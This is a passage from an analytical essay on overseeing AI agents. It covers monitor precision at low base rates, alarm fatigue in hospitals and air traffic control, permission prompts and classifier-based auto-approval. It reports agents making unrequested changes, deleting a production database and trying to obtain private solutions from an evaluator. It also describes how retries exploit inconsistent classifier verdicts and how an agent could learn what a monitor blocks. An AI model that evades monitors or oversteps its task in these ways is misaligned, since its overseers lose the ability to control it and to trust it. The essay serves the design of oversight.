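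| Detector and month | AUROC | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 | Planted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, September | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 | 98 |
| General, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 44 |
| Group theft, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 | 98 |

The general detector had an AUROC of 0.979, but an analyst who reviewed its top 50 days in October would have found only 2 planted days, a precision of 4%. Finding 37 of the 44 planted days would have meant reviewing 5,000 days, at a precision of 0.7%.

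The group-theft detector had a much lower AUROC because it ignored 33 of the planted days, which did not fit its pattern. But it was far better at the top of the list, where 18% of its first 50 days were planted. AUROC compares every planted day with every harmless one, and analysts would never look at most of the harmless ones. The detector's advantage came from knowledge of how such thieves behave, which a purely context-free monitor doesn't have. The detector's pattern also happened to match the crime the red team had planted.

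Goldberg, Young and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, extended the trials to 16 months and 28 scenarios. No single detector was consistently the best. One reached an AUROC of 0.97 in May 2013 but on average did considerably worse than a combination of detectors, which scored between 0.75 and 0.93 depending on the month. An organisation that chose a monitor based on one good month could therefore see it perform worse in later months.

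Analysts can use knowledge that a detector lacks. *Insider-Threat Detection using Gaussian Mixture Models and Sensitivity Profiles*, a 2018 study from Oxford, tried to measure how much this helps. Al Tabash and Happa built a statistical profile of each employee from ten hourly counts, such as logins outside working hours and files copied to a USB drive. They then gave five researchers with threat-detection experience a dashboard showing 36 flagged employees, one of whom was preparing an attack. The participants could take job roles into account or adjust an employee's thresholds, for example if that person had just started a new project.

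All five participants found the insider, three of them only after the experimenters introduced a hint about an employee's behaviour outside the computer logs. They also dismissed between two and six of the 35 false flags, which cut the false alarm rate from 0.04 to between 0.033 and 0.037. Precision rose from 1 in 36 to at most 1 in 30, after an average of 27 minutes' work. The employees were simulated, so the participants didn't know them. A real security team might know that a colleague had changed jobs last week and dismiss more flags, but a study of five people and one scenario can't show how many more.

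### Simulated staff are too well behaved

The Oxford study used simulated employees from the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Much of the research in this field does the same, because companies rarely share real logs and few of those logs have reliable labels. Beadles and Cain (2026) use the same data in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, but follow an earlier warning that it can't substitute for data from real operation.

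One reason is that the simulated companies have unrealistically many malicious users. The version of the data used in Oxford has 70 among 1,000 users, and the version that Beadles and Cain used has 99 among about 2,000. That is 5% to 7% of the workforce, compared with 0.2% in the PRODIGAL trials, where the red team may also have inserted more threats than a real company would have.

Simulated harmless users are also too well behaved. *Benign User Activities that Trigger False Positives in Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey of experts, notes that developers of simulated users typically include only valid interactions that comply with the rules. Real employees might forget passwords, copy files to the wrong folder and install things they shouldn't. A detector tested without such behavior will look more precise than it is. Axelsson suspected a related problem in a large American evaluation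 of intrusion detectors, in which the attacks changed between training and testing. Detection of the new attacks fell sharply but false alarms did not rise, perhaps because the harmless traffic had stayed the same.

Simulated crimes can also be too easy to detect. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a comparison in which existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation with 15 kinds of insider attack. Some studies tune on their test data. Beadles and Cain, for example, combine two residuals, one for whether activity occurred and one for how much, and choose the weights that work best on the test set. They present their work as a study of how anomalies appear in sparse data, not as a measure of real performance.

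Recent studies at least report false alarms more prominently. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of evidence before it raises an alarm. On CERT data, the system made 6.32 false alarms a day, while a simpler system of rules and thresholds made 79.72. Another baseline made only 0.42 a day but found almost no insiders. CERT is not a real enterprise dataset, although the paper calls it one, so the reduction may not carry over to a real company.

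*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports a test of two language models on 381 normal logs and 4 logs containing threats. Both models found all four threats. One also flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal logs, or about 39, so roughly one in eleven of its flags was correct. Its accuracy would have been 99% if it had labelled every log as normal.

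Flynt tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated office records. Eight got the same F1 score of 0.80 at picking out suspicious cases, but their false alarm rates on ordinary activity differed by a factor of about a hundred. These models are semantic monitors, so reading for meaning doesn't by itself guarantee few false alarms. Real threats accounted for 106 of the 2,904 records, or 3.7%, which is low for a benchmark but thousands of times higher than 10 in a million.

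### How rare is danger among agents?

Nobody can look up the base rate of real threats, because the most important ones have not been found. Goldberg and colleagues state that they could not measure PRODIGAL's true precision or false alarm rate, because they knew which activity the red team had planted but not whether any of the 5,500 real employees was also stealing. If a detector had flagged a real thief, the flag would have counted as a false alarm. Axelsson likewise had no data for the figure of two intrusions a day and called such probabilities subjective.

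Counting flags doesn't reveal the base rate either. If a monitor flags a share q of all runs, then

b = (q − f) / (d − f)

With the assumed million runs, q is 1.00089%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 10 dangerous runs in a million. But if the company believes its false alarm rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 122 in a million, about twelve times the true rate. Reviewing a random sample of runs would avoid this problem, but the sample would contain, on average, only one dangerous run per 100,000.

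For ordinary misbehaviour the base rate is much easier to measure, and it is high. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) used language-model classifiers to check about 43,000 runs of coding agents, taken from five weeks of normal use by thousands of developers at Meta. The classifiers found misbehaviour in 29.2% of runs. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%, and some runs had more than one problem. The study required a precision of at least 80% from the classifiers, so up to a fifth of these cases may be mistakes, and the classifiers will have missed others. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got into loops more often.

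A context-free monitor is likely to flag a coding agent that reads the same file twenty times, because that is unusual, even though it is only a nuisance. Flags like this set a minimum for the false alarm rate. If a monitor never flagged a well-behaved run and flagged only one in 30 of the misbehaving ones, it would still flag almost 1% of all runs. Nearly all of those flags would be correct for somebody who wanted to fix bad habits, but false for a security team looking for the ten dangerous runs in a million.

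Irreversible actions are a closer proxy for dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Claude, the company's own model, classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. The company's example is an email to a customer, which the support agent sends all day, so few of these roughly 8,000 calls can have been dangerous. Some of the riskiest groups of calls involved stealing credentials, but Anthropic believes that many of those were tests rather than real attacks. It could not link calls into runs, so the 0.8% can't be converted into a share of runs.

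The same monitor, which detects 90% of its targets and falsely flags 1% of everything else, would look excellent or useless depending on which of these things it was meant to find.

| What the monitor looks for | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any misbehaviour in a run (Nanda and colleagues) | 29.2% | 97% |
| Unrequested changes in a run (Nanda and colleagues) | 6.6% | 86% |
| An irreversible tool call (Anthropic) | 0.8% | 42% |
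| A dangerous run (assumed) | 0.001% | 0.09% |

Checking only irreversible calls would make the monitor more precise. Suppose one irreversible call in 1,000 is dangerous and no reversible call is. The base rate across all calls is then 8 in a million. The monitor's precision among irreversible calls would be 8%, about a hundred times higher than if it checked every call. The gain disappears for any harm that begins with a reversible action, such as reading a file that the agent later leaks.

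The average rate of dangerous runs can also mislead, because they may come in bursts. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, and a planted instruction that works on one of them will probably work on many others. A company might have no dangerous runs for months and then thousands in a day. Most of the monitor's flags could be true that day, but the people reading them would have spent months learning to expect false alarms.

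### Ranking, pooling and counting differently

The arithmetic assumes that the monitor judges each case once and that somebody reviews every flag. Neither has to be so.

Analysts can rank cases from most to least abnormal and review as many as they have time for. In the October trial, the red team planted two groups of three conspirators. Goldberg and colleagues report that, out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked the most abnormal one from one group 17th and the most abnormal one from the other 13th. An analyst reviewing user-days in random order would expect to go through more than 3,000 before reaching the first of the 44 planted ones. This result is consistent with the precision of only 4% in the top 50, which included two planted days. Those two days were still enough to give an analyst a lead on each conspiracy, and the analyst could trace the other members through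 their contacts.

Ranking runs limits the workload, but the precision formula still applies to the runs the analyst reviews. Reviewing the top 50 of a million runs is the same as setting a threshold that flags 50. Precision is 20% if all ten dangerous runs are among those 50, and zero if they all rank around 5,000th. The list also has a top 50 on days with no dangerous runs, so the analyst needs some other way to decide when to stop.

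Another response is to gather evidence about each agent over time. By the formula, each flag multiplies the odds that an agent is dangerous by d/f, which is 0.9/0.01, or 90, for the assumed monitor. Suppose one agent in 100,000 is dangerous and stays dangerous from day to day. An agent flagged once then has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. The chance rises to 7% after flags on two days and 88% after flags on three.

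This depends on the flags being independent, and they often won't be. An agent with an unusual but harmless job will look unusual every day for the same reason, so the later flags add almost no evidence. The overseer must also be able to tell which actions belong to the same agent, which Anthropic could not do for its customers' tool calls. Finally, the agent has to do something abnormal more than once, and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database needed only nine seconds to do it.

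How daily scores are combined also matters. If an employee behaves abnormally on one day in thirty, averaging the month's scores reduces the signal to a thirtieth. Beadles and Cain found that long campaigns in their simulated data showed up in a few highly abnormal periods, and that simple methods which emphasise the extremes were enough to find them. But extremes also occur by chance. With a 1% false alarm rate per day, a harmless agent has a 26% chance of at least one flag in thirty days. In the PRODIGAL trials, a detector that scored each person's whole month placed all six of October's planted culprits in the top 5% of users. This narrows the search usefully, but still leaves about 275 people to investigate.

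Reviewers can also group flags by run instead of reviewing each flagged action separately. Suppose each of the million runs contains 40 tool calls and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, producing 400,000 false flags a day. If the false flags are independent, they fall in about 331,000 different runs, so grouping reduces the number of reviews by less than a fifth. If one odd task typically sets off twenty flags in the same run, grouping reduces it by about 95%. False flags probably do cluster to some extent, since a task that calls for one unusual action often calls for several.

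The choice of unit can greatly change a published score. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* reports that a one-class support vector machine, a standard anomaly detector, had a precision of about 1% when scored per user-day and about 33% when scored per person. The per-person figure is closer to what an analyst needs, because the analyst has to decide whom to investigate. But part of the improvement comes from the data, in which 70 of the 1,000 employees are insiders. Picking names at random would give a precision of 7%, and no real company has so many insiders. Counting per run or per person also gives the reviewer more to read for each flag, because the dangerous action may be one of 40 calls in a run, or one afternoon in a month of somebody's work.

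## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them?

When danger is rare, most flags are false, and the people on duty spend nearly all their time on alarms that need no action. Their response to alarms can then weaken, an effect called alarm fatigue. Hospital researchers have done most of the research on this effect, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that they have not agreed on how to measure it and lack good evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

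### Distrust, overload and lost vigilance

People may be slow to answer an alarm because they have learned that it is usually wrong, a distrust that depends on the share of alarms that are false. Overload can also delay them, and it depends on the total amount of work. A nurse with two patients in trouble at once has to leave one waiting, even if both alarms are real. People also lose vigilance when they watch for hours for something that almost never happens, even with hardly any alarms.

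These causes often occur together but need different remedies. For example, adding staff reduces overload but doesn't give anyone a reason to trust an unreliable alarm.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, the "cry wolf" effect, and missed events reduce reliance. Raising a monitor's threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed events, so people trust its alarms more and its silence less. NLR's *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems* lists dangers of both kinds for a conformance monitor that gives too many nuisance alerts. Controllers may ignore a true alert, or may rely on the monitor so heavily that they overlook a deviation that sets off no alert.

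In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologists Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms are true, they answer about a quarter of them. The trouble is that they don't know which quarter. Someone who answers a share p of alarms at random also answers only a share p of the true ones, so the share of dangerous cases that get both a flag and a response is

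detection rate × precision

A company whose agents complete a million runs a day might get about 10,000 flags, nine of them true. If the share of flags that reviewers opened matched the share that were true, they would open nine a day and find a true one about once every four months.

Matching is also a poor strategy. If checking a flag costs c, and checking a true one prevents a loss of L, then checking is worthwhile whenever

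precision × L > c

When this holds for one flag, it holds for every flag that looks the same, so the reviewer should check all of them or none. At five minutes a flag and a precision of 0.09%, checking is worthwhile if the harm from a missed dangerous run exceeds the value of about 93 hours of a reviewer's time. The harm from a leaked customer table could easily exceed that. So alarms can be worth answering even when almost all of them are false, but people may still stop answering them.

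### Bedside monitors

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

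Nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false, a precision of about 11%. Of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and quickly fatal rhythm, 32% were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm. Even toothbrushing can disturb a patient's signal enough to make it look like a deadly rhythm.

Correct alarms often needed no response either. The monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Many hospital studies therefore count non-actionable alarms, which include both false alarms and true alarms that need no response.

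A few patients set off many of the alarms. One accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 rhythm alarms. Another had a heart rate of 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130, and a persistent irregular rhythm that kept setting off a second alarm. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. An agent with an unusual but legitimate job could also set off repeated false alarms if its monitor uses one threshold for a whole company.

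Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured responses in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by filming 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 13% in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward were actionable. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

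| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: median response | Ward: modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care the slowdown is clear, although the bottom row comes from only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median response time was shortest for the patients with the most alarms, but their slowest responses took longer. A quarter of their alarms still had no response after 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for the patients with the fewest alarms.

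Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could workload. Patients with many alarms may also create more work, and the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for that. The slow responses may even have been sensible, since a nurse who has seen eighty pointless alarms from one restless child has good reason to expect the next one to be pointless too.

A later study by Bonafide and colleagues did not reproduce the main result. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, recent non-actionable alarms made no difference to response time. Other things did:

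- Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4.
- They took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 if not.
- Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes and more experienced ones took 8.8.

Overload would explain why nurses with more patients responded more slowly. Their faster responses to lethal rhythms and to patients who had needed help before look more like judgement than fatigue. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that responses also slowed by 15% with every hour of the shift, which suggests tiredness or lost vigilance. If that slowdown compounded, a nurse would take three times as long to respond after eight hours.

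Bonafide and colleagues suspected that years of pointless alarms might affect nurses more than the alarms of the previous two hours. The slower responses of experienced nurses are consistent with this, though experience may also help nurses recognise harmless alarms. By contrast, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found no more fatigue among those who worked more than eight days a month than among those who worked fewer. A survey this small could have missed a modest difference.

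Leaving an alarm unanswered can be reasonable. According to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), nurses in one study did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary. Counting all unanswered alarms as evidence of fatigue would therefore overstate the amount of fatigue.

Severity labels seem to keep staff responding quickly to the most important alarms even when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments, two of which averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the load in the busier departments, added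 one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms and would add about 27 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm may mean only silencing it, so these times don't show how quickly anyone reached the patient.

### Turning the alarms down

Hospitals can remove many alarms with little effort. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of intensive care research, describes an American trial in which staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43% with no loss of patient safety. However, the trial was not randomised, and only a large study could detect a rise in rare deaths. The review also covers training programmes after which the number of alarms fell and stayed lower.

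A 43% cut reduces overload much more than distrust. Suppose 99 out of 100 alarms are non-actionable, as on the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. Removing 43% of the 99 leaves about 56 and the one actionable alarm, so precision rises from 1% to 1.7%. Staff have far fewer alarms to answer, but they still have good reason to expect that the next one will need no action.

Waiting before sounding an alarm removes even more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) records 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited half a minute would have stayed silent for nearly all of these, but it would also have sounded half a minute late for real emergencies. Waiting works here because a patient's oxygen level can recover by itself. A monitor for AI agents could similarly wait for a second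 or third odd action before alerting anyone, but a sent email or a deleted database does not recover by itself, so the delay would defeat the purpose for actions like these.

### Alerts that controllers had already dealt with

Air traffic controllers also work with alarms that mostly give them no new information. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come too close, and a low-altitude warning signals that an aircraft is too close to the ground. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched radio recordings with 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities to see how controllers responded.

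Controllers did not respond to many of the alerts, and none of these cases led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time (68% for low-altitude warnings). The researchers added these alerts to the ones that got no response to estimate the number of nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but of no use to the controller.

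| Alert | No response | No response, or controller acted first |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, between airports | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, between airports | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 61% | 87% |

A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) counted only the alerts in the first column as unnecessary. The lower figures are more cautious, because an alert that comes after the controller has acted can still be a useful check that the action is working.

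The researchers warned that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether this had happened, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false, at five facilities. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often, so the "cry wolf" effect appeared to be absent. As in the earlier study, controllers often acted before the alert.

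This is the best evidence that false alarms need not ruin people's responses, but it has limits. Five facilities are a small sample for detecting a trend, and about half the alerts were true, a far better record than most monitors for rare events could achieve. Controllers using a West African system, by contrast, had almost no true alerts to learn from. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of the system's 315 conflict alerts from 11 months as false.

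The American controllers were also watching the traffic before an alert came, so they could judge the alert against what they already knew. An overseer of AI agents may lack that knowledge, because a person who supervises a thousand agents learns about a run only when the monitor flags it.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A conflict alert had sounded in the control tower about 20 seconds earlier.

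According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a statement by the head of the US accident investigation board, the controller responded to the conflict within two seconds of the alert by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor pilot answered that they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. The controller later recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted him.

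Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that conflict alerts were common at the airport, that desensitisation was a concern, and that the alert looked and sounded the same regardless of how serious the conflict was. The alert before the collision was one of nearly half a dozen that evening, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the controller never issued the formal safety alert that would have warned the crew how close the jet was.

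The investigation found more evidence of overload than of distrust. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, with up to 12 aircraft and 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. When the alert sounded, an assistant whose duties included watching for conflicts was writing down what the helicopters were doing. Wilson thought the supervisor, who had been in that position for over two hours, was probably less alert as well.

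The controller responded to the conflict by asking the pilot about it, and accepted the pilot's confident answer. Investigators think the crew may have been looking at a different aircraft. The pilot had no reason to lie and was probably mistaken. A reviewer who responds to a flag by asking the agent for an explanation can be misled in the same way, even if the agent is honest.

### Approving what an agent does

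An agent monitor's flags resemble computer security alarms more than heart monitor alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that most of the alarms the practitioners called false were "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected its target behaviour, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation in that organisation. Sommer and Paxson described this semantic gap, which a better sensor would not close.

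The permission prompt has so far been the most common alarm for people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. These prompts are about the crudest context-free flag possible, because the type of action triggers them whether or not the action is unusual.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred deserved refusal.

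To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since roughly 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Part of the decline may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because those who approve quickly probably get through more of them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts,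 but Willison (2026), a software developer who asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe.

The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, but only 3% of its permission requests. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, since plans come up less often and a user can reject one for taking the wrong approach. Still, users clearly read some of what an agent asks them to approve.

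Many users also switch the prompts off, as hospital staff sometimes permanently silence a monitor. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a standing rule that allows some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

### From approving to interrupting

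People who stop approving an agent's actions can still oversee it. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% as they gained experience. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

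The figures can't show whether experienced users intervene at the right moments, because an interruption may prevent a disaster or only correct a variable name. The experienced group also consists of people who kept using the product, and they may have differed from less experienced users from the start.

Independent data suggest that people pay attention mainly to results. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. They interrupted it or objected to what it had produced in 50.2% of prompts. A user can see that a feature doesn't work and wants it fixed, whereas a permission prompt concerns a harm that almost never occurs. Most of this criticism comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

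People also supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### When a model answers first

Companies have responded by putting a language model between the agent and the person. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (2026) describes the version built by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Rules and sandboxes handle most actions, and a classifier reviews the rest before they run, blocking about 4% of those it reviews. When an action is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue. The user hears about the block only if the agent can't.

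About 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The reduction is probably large, but its size can't be calculated from these figures because the first is a share of chats among all users and the second is a share of actions at a few companies.

Anthropic's auto mode works similarly. A false alarm makes the agent retry once, and the system calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it stops the agent.

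Much of the hospital and aviation evidence doesn't apply to a model in this role. A classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test its block rate was the same however long the session had lasted. If it judges each action separately, past false alarms can't make it distrust new ones, though it might develop a similar distrust if its designers showed it a long record of harmless flags. More flags mean higher computing costs, which a company can pay far more easily than it can hire a hundred reviewers.

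A model may give different verdicts on the same action, which Gomes and McPeak call flapping. For example, it may allow the action six times out of ten and block it the other four. Easy retries make this worse. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being blocked, and the system calls a person after three blocks in a row, an agent that kept trying would get through about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) before anyone was called. Cursor's developers look for such cases and tighten the instructions until the verdicts are consistent. An agent working against its overseers could also learn from each explanation what the classifier blocks.

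Users who answer the classifier's alarms get few of them, so losing vigilance is a bigger danger than alarm fatigue. In Anthropic's internal traffic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. A user who is prompted so rarely has little reason to distrust a prompt, but may no longer be following the agent's work closely enough to judge it. The user also comes to assume that an action is safe if the classifier doesn't flag it, so the harmful actions it misses do more damage than they would if someone were still watching.

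People also can't be expected to catch the dangerous commands that the model misses. In the tester study, the classifier would have allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They might have done better if they hadn't answered dozens of routine prompts beforehand. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users see only those requests, they may read them as critically as they now read plans.

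## Which dangerous actions look normal, and how much does reading intent add?

A context-free monitor doesn't flag a harmful action that matches its plan or baseline, whatever the threshold, so people get no alert to respond to. The mining traffic from Alibaba's agent ROME stood out, but an agent can also do damage with actions that look routine. Sometimes a more detailed plan or baseline would reveal the damage, but in other cases recognising it requires understanding the task.

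### Harm that the plan includes

Suppose a manager tells the customer-support agent to send a supplier every complaint about its products, and the approved plan contains the step "email complaints to supplier". Some of the complaints include customers' home addresses and medical details. The agent follows the plan exactly, so the residual is zero. It would still be zero with a more detailed plan, which would only describe the same email more precisely. Somebody has to notice that the step is harmful, either when approving the plan or when reading the message.

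Such harm is harder to see when an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, called a subagent, which works only from the instruction it receives. If the first agent gives a harmful instruction, that instruction still looks fully authorised in the subagent's record. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results return to the first agent, because something the subagent read may have redirected it.

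### A usual action on the wrong target

In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A monitor that logs only tool names would record a routine deletion.

A finer reference can catch this if it includes the fact that makes the target wrong. With a list of who owns each job, the monitor could compare the expected owner with the actual one. The same approach works for destinations. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination before the upload runs, and a context-free monitor could do the same by comparing the address with an approved list.

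Some wrong targets don't appear on any list. Suppose a man writes to the support agent, says he is a customer's husband and asks where her parcel is going. His email address is new, but so are many genuine customers' addresses, so flagging new addresses would cause many false alarms. Whether he should have the information depends on facts that aren't in the company's logs.

### Harm spread over many ordinary steps

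A monitor that scores each step or each day separately can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the support agent normally looks up an average of 2,000 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 100, and then starts copying 100 extra records a day. A monitor with a threshold of three standard deviations above the average would flag only about one in 44 of those days.

Adding up the excess works better. After n days the agent has taken 100n extra records. If the days are independent, ordinary variation in the total has a standard deviation of 100√n, so the excess is

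100n / (100√n) = √n

standard deviations above normal. It reaches five after 25 days, when the agent has copied 2,500 records. If a thousand copies of the agent each took 100 extra records a day, they would copy all 200,000 in two days, probably before any single copy's running total stood out. But the combined total for all the copies would be about 32 standard deviations too high on the first day. Real workloads rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower.

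Running totals help only when the harm builds up in something the monitor counts. A sequence of different steps can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. On one task, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to get them from the system that evaluated the work. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. A capable agent may also learn what a monitor looks for and avoid it.

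OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks a run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

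This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, and a replayed run can differ from the original. Some severity ratings also depended on luck. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

A context-free monitor can also score whole runs, but it would need many earlier runs of the same kind for comparison. Few organisations will have those for open-ended research tasks that last for days.

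### Harm that was already in the baseline

Suppose the support agent has always copied each customer's full record, including payment details, into a log that all staff can read. Every run in the baseline does this, so a monitor would be more likely to flag a run that *didn't* leak the details. A more fine-grained baseline doesn't help, because it still includes the leak as normal behaviour. Somebody has to find the leak by reading the runs, or write a rule that forbids it.

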